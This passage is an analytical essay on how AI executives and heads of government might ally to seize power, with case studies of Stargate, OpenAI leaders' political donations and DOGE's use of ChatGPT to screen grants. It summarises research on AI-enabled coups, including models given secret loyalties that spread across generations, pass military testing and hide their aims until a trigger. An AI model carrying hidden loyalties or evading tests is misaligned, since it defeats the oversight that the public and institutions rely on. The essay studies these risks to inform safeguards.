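# AI executives as partners of political leaders rather than independent power seekers

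## Who might use AI to take power, and where an alliance fits

A power grab is a gain of political power by someone who escapes the checks that should limit it, such as courts, legislatures, elections or, inside a company, the board. A small group of researchers now studies whether advanced AI would make power grabs easier, and who would be well placed to attempt one. They usually list the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers separately, but some of these people also work together. The head of an AI company can offer a president models, data centres and money, and the president can offer contracts, permits and protection in return. Since January 2025 the United States has had several partnerships roughly like this, and several public quarrels between the same kinds of people. These provide some evidence of how such partnerships work, well before AI can replace an army.

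Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models of their time. An AI executive is someone who leads one of these companies or a firm they depend on, such as a chip maker.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak information, or work slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI that follows the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state, the dictator would no longer need these supporters, and they would lose their leverage over the dictator.

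A military coup currently depends on the choices of many people besides the plotters. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained why in episode *46* (2025) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He relied on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing each military unit that the others have already joined them. This is why they seize radio stations and announce victory early. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stands aside. But holding the country afterwards takes cooperation from the rest of society. Davidson gave the example of officers in Ghana who took power, governed amid wide discontent and eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Plotters would not need to convince loyal military AI, and automated workers could replace the officials and employees whose cooperation those officers lacked.

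The same reasoning applies outside the army. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. A large enough AI workforce makes most of that persuasion unnecessary.

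None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that make it less likely: rivals might quickly catch up with whoever is ahead, commercial competition might keep strong models available to ordinary customers, and AI might make government more transparent. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that one company could pull far ahead on its own, but weaker grounds for doubting that it could do so with the help of a government, which can restrict competitors or merge all development into a single project.

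### The Forethought report

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published the most detailed treatment, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. By 2030, they estimate, an AI company could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. They identify three features of this AI that would raise the risk of a coup, even in an established democracy.

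Singular loyalty means that an AI system is openly built to obey one person or a small group above law and institutions. In one of the report's illustrations, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. All of this happens openly, and some of it may be lawful. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that a literal reading of its text might not rule out a robot army that answers to the president.

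An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or institution while covertly serving someone else. Forethought describes how such loyalties could spread. A chief executive replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and eventually the company's systems design weapons for the armed forces. Even careful testing by the army may find nothing, because the tampering took place years earlier and the systems have since had every opportunity to prepare for the tests. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, although Davidson and colleagues judged the deception of 2025 models basic and easy to discover.

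The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI capabilities than everyone else. It can arise between companies, as costs rise and fewer firms can keep up, and within a company, as executives restrict the best models to themselves. A chief executive might cite productivity to demand unmonitored use, and a president might cite national security.

Exclusive access is also the factor that has changed fastest. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to carry out targeted disruption, which falls well short of running a country but is relevant to the early stages of a coup. *The coup that arrived early*, a critical reading of the Forethought report, accepts that Anthropic's restrictions were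 defensible but objects that the report gives no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of access. The objection seems right, because the two look the same from outside on the day of release. Much depends on who else can see how those with access use the model, and on whether the officials among them act as overseers or as partners.

The three factors reinforce one another. AI systems that openly obey a chief executive are the obvious tool for planting secret loyalties in later systems. A head of state with exclusive access to a brilliant AI political adviser could ask it how to get AI loyal only to the head of state into the army.

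Forethought expects the greatest danger from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A project leader would most likely use secret loyalties, or would build a vast automated industry and convert it to making weapons when the government tried to intervene. A head of state would more likely attempt an executive coup by removing the limits on their own office, often step by step. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Military officials might hack the AI system that advises their fellow officers, so that it told all of them at the same time that a coup had already succeeded.

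Later summaries kept this division. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* draws largely on the Forethought report and describes separate pathways for AI developers, military coups and political leaders, but no joint pathway. Alliances do appear in the literature, but as background. In the fictional scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company holds three of the nine seats, supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, and eventually steers its decisions. The arrangement with the government serves as the setting for the company's rise, and the scenario includes little about what the officials wanted from it or whether they could have left.

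### What an executive and a leader each lack

One way to compare those who might use AI to take power is by means, motive and opportunity, or what they could do, what they want, and whether circumstances let them act. Considered separately, an AI executive and a head of government each have a large gap in at least one of the three.

The executive's first means of taking power is access to the models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, where insiders have privileged access and a build-up of power could go undetected. The head of the company is especially hard to restrain. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that senior leaders can often override security controls and can find a justification for unusual access. Davidson told AXRP that a company has exclusive access by default,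 whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get it.

The executive has no lawful force, or any public mandate to use it. Arms manufacturers have long been in a similar position, and Davidson knew of none that had staged a coup. Davidson suggested this was because weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are committed to the rule of law, and because a country buys from several manufacturers, all of whom would have to collude. Both obstacles could disappear if weapons became autonomous and one AI company became dominant. Until then, an executive who wanted control of the armed forces would have to get it by stealth, at considerable risk. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover its secret loyalty to the executive five years later with a better test. Armed forces also use hundreds of different specialised systems, and contractors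 would review the designs.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised another deterrent, arguing that an executive who can give an AI hidden loyalties should worry that it already has hidden goals of its own. Davidson was not persuaded, because the company might have private tests that its AI had never learned to pass, but granted that a company that was really worried about this would hesitate to push its systems into the military.

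There is little evidence about AI executives' motives. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how dubious that is. Davidson expected, more modestly, that many executives will want somewhat more influence than they have, and cited Elon Musk, who by Davidson's account altered the prompts of the chatbot Grok to promote political views he liked. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI is far more egregious, and Davidson thought it might well be a step too far. Helping an elected leader is much easier on the conscience than plotting against one. An executive can help for ordinary commercial reasons or out of patriotism, and may never have to decide to seize power.

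As for opportunity, the state can still stop a company that acts alone. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do and that there is no stable balance between AI firms and the state. But its main example is the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows how much a government can hurt a company whose models it wants.

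A head of government starts from nearly the opposite position. The office comes with armed forces, prosecutors, a budget and authority over officials. A leader also does not need AI with hidden loyalties, because a president can openly argue that military AI obviously ought to follow the commander-in-chief. The motive requires less speculation too, since leaders often try to stay in office or widen their powers. Forethought adds that leaders have reasons to want loyal AI even if they do not plan to seize power.

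But the leader has no frontier models, few of the chips and almost none of the engineers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) connects this to older research on why rulers both need and fear their armies. AI lets the state do more but makes the ruler depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them, so those companies are to some extent in the position that generals used to hold.

A serious objection is that a leader with an army can simply take what is missing. Davidson thought that if there were several AI companies, they might be in a weak position to resist a government that demanded systems without guardrails. If so, the executive is a supplier under orders, and the case is an ordinary coup by a political leader with better tools. This will sometimes be the right description. Yet compulsion is slow and public. Engineers can resign, a company can fight in court, and the government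 needs next year's model as well as this year's. A willing executive spares the leader most of this trouble and in return gets a lawful reason to put the company's systems at the centre of the state, which would be hard for the executive to get alone.

The alliance also removes the obstacle each partner would otherwise be to the other. Much of the hope in Forethought's report rests on powerful actors keeping one another in check. Two checks that might work are an AI company refusing a president's improper request and a president enforcing the law against an AI company. If the company and the president join forces, other institutions have to make up for the loss of both checks. The partners still have reason to be wary of each other because, as the report says of coup leaders in general, whoever controls the AI afterwards could replace even their closest allies with it.

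### What counts as an executive-state coalition

An executive-state coalition is an alliance in which an AI executive and a head of government each supply something the other needs to gain or keep power. The arrangement must also weaken a check on at least one partner. Without this second condition, a loose reading of the definition would cover almost every large company in a capital city, since governments buy software, companies lobby, and ministers subsidise industries they think important.

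Government contracts, campaign spending and access to leaders do not by themselves make a coalition. According to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Such a contract leaves the checks on both sides unchanged if the legislature controls the budget, auditors can read the contract and the department can change supplier. The same article reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Spending on that scale may be bad for elections, but the AI companies and their executives backed different candidates, and no head of government gave anything in exchange. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* records that the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined the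 heads of state at the Group of Seven meeting in June 2026. Their attendance did not take away anyone's ability to overrule them.

Any of these arrangements could become a coalition under different terms. A military contract would do so if it put the AI systems under the president's personal control, or if the president rewarded the company by dropping an antitrust case. A programme of cheap land and fast permits for data centres is industrial policy if any firm can apply under published rules, but it starts to look like a coalition if permits depend on an executive's support for the leader and no court or committee can review the decision.

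The Star describes an older case near the boundary between ordinary influence and the weakening of a check on power. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held stock in the East India Company or drew its pay. These ties began as investment and patronage of a kind common at the time, but Parliament was also the body that could discipline the Company. Its ability to do so weakened once enough members stood to lose money from it.

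One way to apply the test is to name an institution and something it could do before the arrangement that it now cannot do or would not dare to do. The institution may be part of the company. A board that can no longer dismiss its chief executive, because only that person has the president's trust, has lost a power just as a legislature does when it can no longer see a budget. The test does not require bad intent. It does not require illegality either, because executive coups often proceed through changes to the law. A deal between a company and a government can also strengthen checks. Forethought, for example, recommends contracts that let each side veto especially dangerous projects. The test is hard to apply because most large deals weaken some check slightly. The useful finding in a real case will usually be how much a check weakened and for how long.

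What an AI executive and a political leader have given each other helps to show whether they are allied. The executive might have given money, models, staff or public support. Promises need to be distinguished from deliveries, because a leader can benefit politically from a promised investment that never arrives. On the leader's side, it matters whether the benefit was something only that leader could grant, such as a pardon or an exemption, or something any government would have offered a large employer.

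Each partner's exit option, meaning what that partner could do if the alliance ended and what they would lose by doing it, shows who depends on whom. The partners' warmth in public does not. A president who can switch to a rival model within months has a good exit option. An executive whose company depends on federal contracts has a poor one, unless the government's own systems would stop working without the company.

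Alliances between powerful people often end in a quarrel or an election. Some of the favors the partners did each other may end then too, but the effects of others outlast both partners. For instance, an agency may have lost the staff who used to inspect the company, or the military may have a system that only one supplier can maintain.

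## The Stargate announcement of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the first full day of Donald Trump's second term, three company leaders joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle. Trump promised at least $500 billion of investment and more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" (official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025).

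SoftBank and OpenAI worded their joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), more carefully, writing that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion at once. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, where a sister project, Stargate UAE, later followed. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. OpenAI described the first $100 billion as private capital, according to Fortune (2025).

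### What Trump offered and what already existed

All three executives gave Trump the credit. Ellison said the project would "simply be impossible" without the president. Son said the partners would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost, and that they had signed the day before, on inauguration day. Son also said that he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, that Trump had told him to "go for $200", and that he had now come back with $500 billion. A few minutes later, Trump described the $500 billion as additional to Son's earlier pledge, so the two men were apparently counting the money differently.

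Ellison's own remarks make it hard to take "impossible" literally. He said the first data centres were already under construction in Texas, with ten buildings of half a million square feet each and ten more to come. Data Center Dynamics thought this was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, on a site leased from the developer Crusoe. RTÉ also recalled a March 2024 report that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre project for 2028, including a supercomputer called Stargate. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find new partners whoever was president, because the deal made it less reliant on Microsoft's infrastructure, as Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) pointed out. Trump's victory may well have increased what SoftBank was willing to promise. It certainly influenced when and where the companies made the promise, and S&P Global's *SoftBank,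 OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) says OpenAI chose the date deliberately to benefit from the political publicity.

Trump's side of the bargain was mostly to help the companies build quickly. He said he would help "a lot through emergency declarations", because "we have to get this stuff built". Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and he said the government would make it easy for the companies to generate it at their own sites. He had already declared a national energy emergency, which he presented as help for energy production in general. When a reporter asked whether he would cancel Joe Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, he said no, because it sounded like something he would like. Nothing he offered that day was reserved for OpenAI.

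At the same press conference, Trump was asked whether Musk might buy TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. He said he would like Ellison to buy it too and began to negotiate in front of the cameras. He said the app was worthless without a government permit and worth perhaps a trillion dollars with one, so the buyer should give half of it to the United States in return for the permit. "Sounds like a good deal to me, Mr. President," Ellison replied. The offer had nothing to do with data centres, but in making it Trump publicly showed one of Stargate's investors how much could depend on the president's goodwill.

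### Musk's claim about the money

Within hours, Elon Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI and also had a White House job, attacked the project on his social network X. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote, adding that SoftBank had secured "well under $10B". Altman replied "wrong, as you surely know" and, according to Axios' *Musk vs. Altman (and Trump)* (2025), suggested that Musk cared more about his own ambitions than about the national interest.

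The two claims are closer than they sound. Musk was talking about money already in hand, but part of the first $100 billion was always going to be debt from outside lenders, which SoftBank was responsible for raising. Musk could have been right about SoftBank's finances in January but wrong about whether the data centres would get built.

Trump declined to take sides. Asked whether Musk's criticism bothered him, he said, "No, it doesn't. He hates one of the people in the deal." Fortune (2025) relayed Politico's reporting that Trump's staff were "furious" and that one Trump ally complained the president had no leverage over Musk. Trump neither defended the financing he had announced two days earlier nor punished Musk, his adviser, for disparaging it. Even if OpenAI had gained a patron in Trump, he would not take its side against Musk, a richer friend.

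### What the partners had financed by late 2026

One of the largest projects since then is at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI joins PORTS-Pike project* (2026), does not use the Stargate name, but SoftBank is again raising much of the money and OpenAI will again use the computers. In August 2026 OpenAI took a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available.

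The partners expect the first 800 megawatts of the Ohio capacity, about a tenth of the total, in 2028 and the rest by 2032. Son had told Trump that the $500 billion would come "within your term", which ends in January 2029.

Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, puts the power plant at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion, while the chips will reportedly cost hundreds of billions. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and guaranteeing credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover the difference, up to $105 billion. This suggests a milder version of Musk's point, that OpenAI's promise to pay rent for 20 years was not enough by itself, because landlords do not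 usually need such a guarantee.

Oracle's part of the programme raised similar questions. *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Oracle announced it had all the funding it needed to carry out its contract with OpenAI, after selling shares and bonds that month and obtaining credit from its suppliers. Oracle, a main partner, still felt the need to give this assurance 22 months after the White House event.

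The federal government has contributed much more to the Ohio project than it did at the Roosevelt Room announcement. The campus lies partly on land that the Department of Energy controls, and the plant was on a list of 16 federal sites where the department could invite technology companies, as Newsday (2026) reported when officials launched the project in March. The Commerce Department also joined the partnership. Baxtel, a data centre industry site, reports that $33.3 billion of Japanese funding will pay for the gas-fired power plant, which the US government will own. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for its leadership in redeveloping the site.

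There are limits to what a president can deliver, though. According to OpenAI's announcement, the project depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Residents matter too, and a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The pledge would not cover a leased campus like the one in Ohio, although OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades there. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would keep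 building even though the Democrats had just won the midterm elections.

### Donations by OpenAI's leaders

Altman used to give mainly to Democrats, including six-figure sums to help elect Biden in 2020. Massoglia (2025), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, traces the change. After the 2024 election, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, the largest direct political contribution he had made up to then. A week before the inauguration, and about a week before the Stargate event, another company he had co-founded, Tools for Humanity, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also gave $1 million each to the inauguration, so the size of Altman's personal gift was not unusual. He kept some Democratic ties, and reportedly hosted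 a fundraiser for Senator Mark Warner in March 2025.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025, according to Market Realist, which cites federal campaign finance records. CNN's Schouten calculated in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* that the $25 million was almost a quarter of what the committee raised in the second half of that year.

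The Brockmans' contribution was a smaller share of everything MAGA Inc. raised. MAGA Inc. (2025) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it received $176.9 million in the first half of 2025, before the Brockmans gave anything. In its filing for July 2026, MAGA Inc. (2026) reported another $111.6 million since January and $403.5 million in the bank. By mid-October 2026 the total raised had reached $449.4 million, about one-eighteenth of it from the Brockmans, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, which compiles the filings.

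Trump could not run again, but he still needed a friendly Congress, and the fund did not get him one. MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who won. By PaidForPolitics' count, only 1% of the committee's general-election spending in races called by late November had backed the winner.

The Brockmans gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the other main backer. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* explains that the network's main goal is a single federal framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. The network supports friendly candidates in both parties, but Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that it would align with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The network is therefore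 an ally of the administration on policy, although it isn't a fund for the president.

*Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays The Intercept's analysis of election records, which found that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state AI bill and who lost. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that two committees in the network were using shell companies to hide how they spent their money. The commission was poorly equipped to police such conduct because it had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after Trump fired a Democratic commissioner and a Republican one resigned.

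OpenAI employees criticised Brockman's gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and some said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. In June 2026 OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had been expecting a second $25 million. This account comes from *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Some of the resistance to the alliance therefore came from OpenAI's own employees, whom the company would need less once AI could do their jobs.

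The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive midterm races called by the morning after the vote, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

### An endorsement or a patron

On one reading, Trump did what presidents commonly do and stood beside investors who promised jobs. The companies brought private money and a project already under construction, and got a boost from the White House. Trump said he wanted AI infrastructure in the United States to compete with China. A president with that aim would also offer the whole industry help with power and land, keep a useful order from his predecessor, and shrug when one AI executive insulted another. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that in March 2026 Trump asked technology companies to promise to generate the electricity for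 their data centres themselves, a burden that fell on OpenAI and its competitors alike.

The other reading is that OpenAI was acquiring a political patron. This reading rests on the donations, the executives' insistence that they owed everything to Trump, and the federal land and power plant in Ohio. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. The administration did adopt much of what the industry wanted. Trump rescinded Biden's AI safety rules on inauguration day, and in July 2025 he published an AI plan with more than 90 federal actions, many of them similar to what the industry's lobbyists had proposed.

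The timing and size of the donations do not fit a simple purchase of Trump's support for Stargate. The $6 million from Altman and Tools for Humanity came before the Stargate event, but it was small beside what others gave. The Brockmans' $25 million came eight months after the event, when Trump had already endorsed the project and published the plan. It could have been a reward, a payment towards future favours, or support for policies the Brockmans liked anyway, and the filings do not show which. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) lists donors who received something only a president could give them, such as an ambassador's post or a relative's pardon, but for the Brockmans it names only a policy that the whole AI industry favoured.

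It is also hard to name a check that the arrangement weakened. The boldest attempt was a ban on state AI laws, which Republicans put into Trump's budget bill in 2025. The ban would have benefited Altman's company, but all but one senator voted to remove it. The emergency declarations could have weakened environmental review, but according to OpenAI, the Ohio project still had reviews ahead of it in August 2026. Trump did damage the election commission, but that harmed oversight of every donor, and he fired the Democratic commissioner before the Brockmans made their gifts.

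On this evidence, Stargate was an endorsement in January 2025 and has since become closer to mutual dependence, but it does not meet the test for an executive-state coalition. The Ohio lease is the part most likely to matter later. It will run for decades on land that the federal government partly controls, and, if Baxtel is right, the site will use electricity from a plant that the government owns. Every president for the next 20 years, including those whom nobody at OpenAI has thanked or given money to, would therefore have some leverage over the company, which may by then be running much of its research there.

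## Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Elon Musk was much more closely allied with Trump than Altman was, because he spent far more on Trump's election and then took a job in the government. Besides X and xAI, which makes Grok, Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, whose satellite internet service is Starlink. *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that he supported Democrats until 2022. In 2024 he spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to power, according to the political analyst Ian Bremmer in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. That was about twelve times what the Brockmans would later give MAGA Inc. Bremmer thought Trump had rewarded Musk with "sweeping authority over the federal government". Several lawsuits concerned how much authority Musk really had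 and whether he held it lawfully.

### An adviser on paper

Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025), renamed a White House technology office and set up a temporary organisation inside it that would close on 4 July 2026. Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, which only Congress can create. Its administrator reported to the White House chief of staff. Every agency had 30 days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Agencies also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

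Formally, these teams only advised. The order left agency heads' legal powers unchanged, and its stated purpose was to modernise the government's technology. A further order on 26 February required agency heads to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with their DOGE team leader, and to cancel or change them where appropriate.

The administration argued that it was making the bureaucracy answer to voters. The White House's *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025) promised to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity". The argument has some merit. An elected president is entitled to direct the executive branch. GIS Reports' *States vs. silicon* mentions that the Department of Veterans Affairs still keeps patient data on systems from the 1980s, and a president who wants to fix such problems might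 sensibly ask for help from someone who has built large engineering companies. But none of this requires an adviser to make decisions that Congress has assigned to somebody else, which was the issue in most of the lawsuits.

Musk was a special government employee, a category meant for outsiders who work for the government for at most 130 days a year. They can keep their private jobs, but a criminal statute generally forbids them to take part in government matters that affect their own finances. The Senate did not vote on Musk's appointment. Notice & Comment's *Deposing the Sorcerer’s Apprentice* (2026) recounts the government lawyers' defence that Musk could not be an "officer of the United States", because no law had created his job and it was not a continuing one. Five weeks after the order, the White House disclosed that a little-known official, Amy Gleason, had been DOGE's acting administrator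 almost from the beginning.

### Who closed USAID

On 3 February 2025 Musk wrote on X, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." Congress had established USAID, the American foreign aid agency, in law. Its head needed Senate confirmation, but the agency had no confirmed head at the time.

Twenty-six current or recently fired USAID employees and contractors sued, citing the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how the government appoints people who exercise significant authority and requires Senate approval for the most senior. The Justice Department replied that the "undisputed evidence" showed USAID's own leaders were responsible (Michigan Public, 2025). In March, Judge Theodore Chuang disagreed and found that Musk had probably decided to close the headquarters and the website without the authority to do so. He wrote that the only people known to be associated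 with those decisions were Musk and DOGE team members (CBS News).

Chuang also found that Musk had "firm control over DOGE" and had probably acted as its administrator, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025). Chuang ordered DOGE to restore the employees' email and payment systems. He forbade it to fire anyone or cancel contracts at USAID without permission from an official with the legal authority to give it. An appeals court suspended the order within two weeks.

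Even if the order had been in force, the government could have satisfied it easily by giving DOGE's people the authority they lacked. Jeremy Lewin, the DOGE team leader at USAID, also received the duties of a deputy administrator there. The plaintiffs wanted to know exactly when he received them, because it mattered whether the closure came first.

In February 2026 it was still unclear who had made the decision to dismantle the agency. Chuang had ordered the government to produce documents showing who approved each step and when, and it had produced none. He concluded that officials had given the key orders orally, so he allowed the plaintiffs to question Musk, Lewin and another official, Peter Marocco, under oath. *Notice & Comment*'s article points out that Musk had claimed to have dismantled the agency but disclaimed responsibility once a court began to examine the matter. Disclaiming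 responsibility would have been harder for someone in a formal post, because the decision would legally have been theirs.

The closure also disabled some of the government's own scrutiny. USAID's inspector general warned in February 2025 that the staff cuts and email restrictions had left oversight of humanitarian aid "largely nonoperational". More than $489 million of food was sitting in ports, warehouses and ships, at risk of spoiling or being diverted.

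Fourteen states made broader claims in a lawsuit against Musk, DOGE and Trump. They alleged that Musk was behind dismantled agencies, thousands of dismissals and haphazard access to sensitive data, according to an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser* reports that a judge let a challenge to Musk's role go ahead. These rulings allowed plaintiffs to pursue their claims but did not find that the claims were true.

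Musk's practical authority depended on Trump's willingness to back him, and Trump limited it in March after Musk clashed with cabinet members, according to *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026). This AI-assisted blog post compiles press reports and is the source for several details below.

### Two recruits and a chatbot

The clearest picture of DOGE at work comes from a much smaller agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, which pays for research, books and exhibitions. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that DOGE had cancelled the agency's grants unlawfully. The ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), reconstructs what happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

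Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders on 12 March 2025. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. DOGE officials had recruited them, and the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, had put them on its payroll. They belonged to a team assigned to what Cavanaugh called "useless small agencies".

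Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity programmes, environmental justice and "gender ideology", so the endowment's staff had already rated the grants made under Biden for any connection with these subjects. Fox then ran his own search of the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". Next, he took the grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to those subjects, gave each short description to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation.

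Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it would apply the term. ChatGPT labeled a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses as DEI, citing the light they would shed on Jewish thought. It also labeled as DEI a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

In the first three days of April, more than 1,400 grantees received notices cancelling over $100 million in grants. By law, the endowment's chair decides on new grants after hearing from a council of private citizens, and chairs had followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. No law gave DOGE any authority over the grants. McMahon found that its officials had nonetheless "exercised decisive authority", and that the cancellations also violated the First Amendment and the constitutional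 guarantee of equal protection.

This is a small example of what Forethought worries about on a large scale. Reviewing 1,400 grants properly would have taken many people who knew the subjects, and some of them might have objected or worked slowly. With AI, Fox and Cavanaugh needed less than three weeks. In an agency whose acting chairman was himself hoping for "a clean slate", their AI only had to supply reasons faster than a person could, and it did not have to be good at the job or loyal to anyone.

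ChatGPT is also OpenAI's product, and nothing in McMahon's account involves Grok. In 2025 Musk mainly contributed money, recruits and an enormous audience on X to the alliance, and his AI company seems to have mattered much less.

Still, DOGE passes the test that Stargate failed. Before 2025, people to whom Congress had given no say over a grant could not interfere with it once it was awarded, but for several weeks that year they could. The Senate could normally reject a president's choice to lead the closing of an agency, but it had no vote on Musk. Trump received money and a person willing to make unpopular cuts, and Musk received power over the state that he could not have gotten anywhere else. They had an executive-state coalition from January to May 2025, although AI did little of its work.

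### Payment, Social Security and tax records

DOGE's access to government data is better documented than what its staff did with the data. The Guardian reported in early 2025 that DOGE had obtained full access to the federal payment system. Its staff also obtained access to files on millions of people at the Social Security Administration, whose records include Social Security numbers, bank details and medical histories.

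A former acting chief of staff there explained that fraud reviews normally begin with anonymised data, and that reviewers open individual files only when something looks suspicious. In April 2025 a federal judge set similar limits for DOGE. Its staff could see anonymised records once they had completed the usual training and background checks, and could see particular personal files if they explained in writing why they needed them. The appeals court voted nine to six against suspending these limits.

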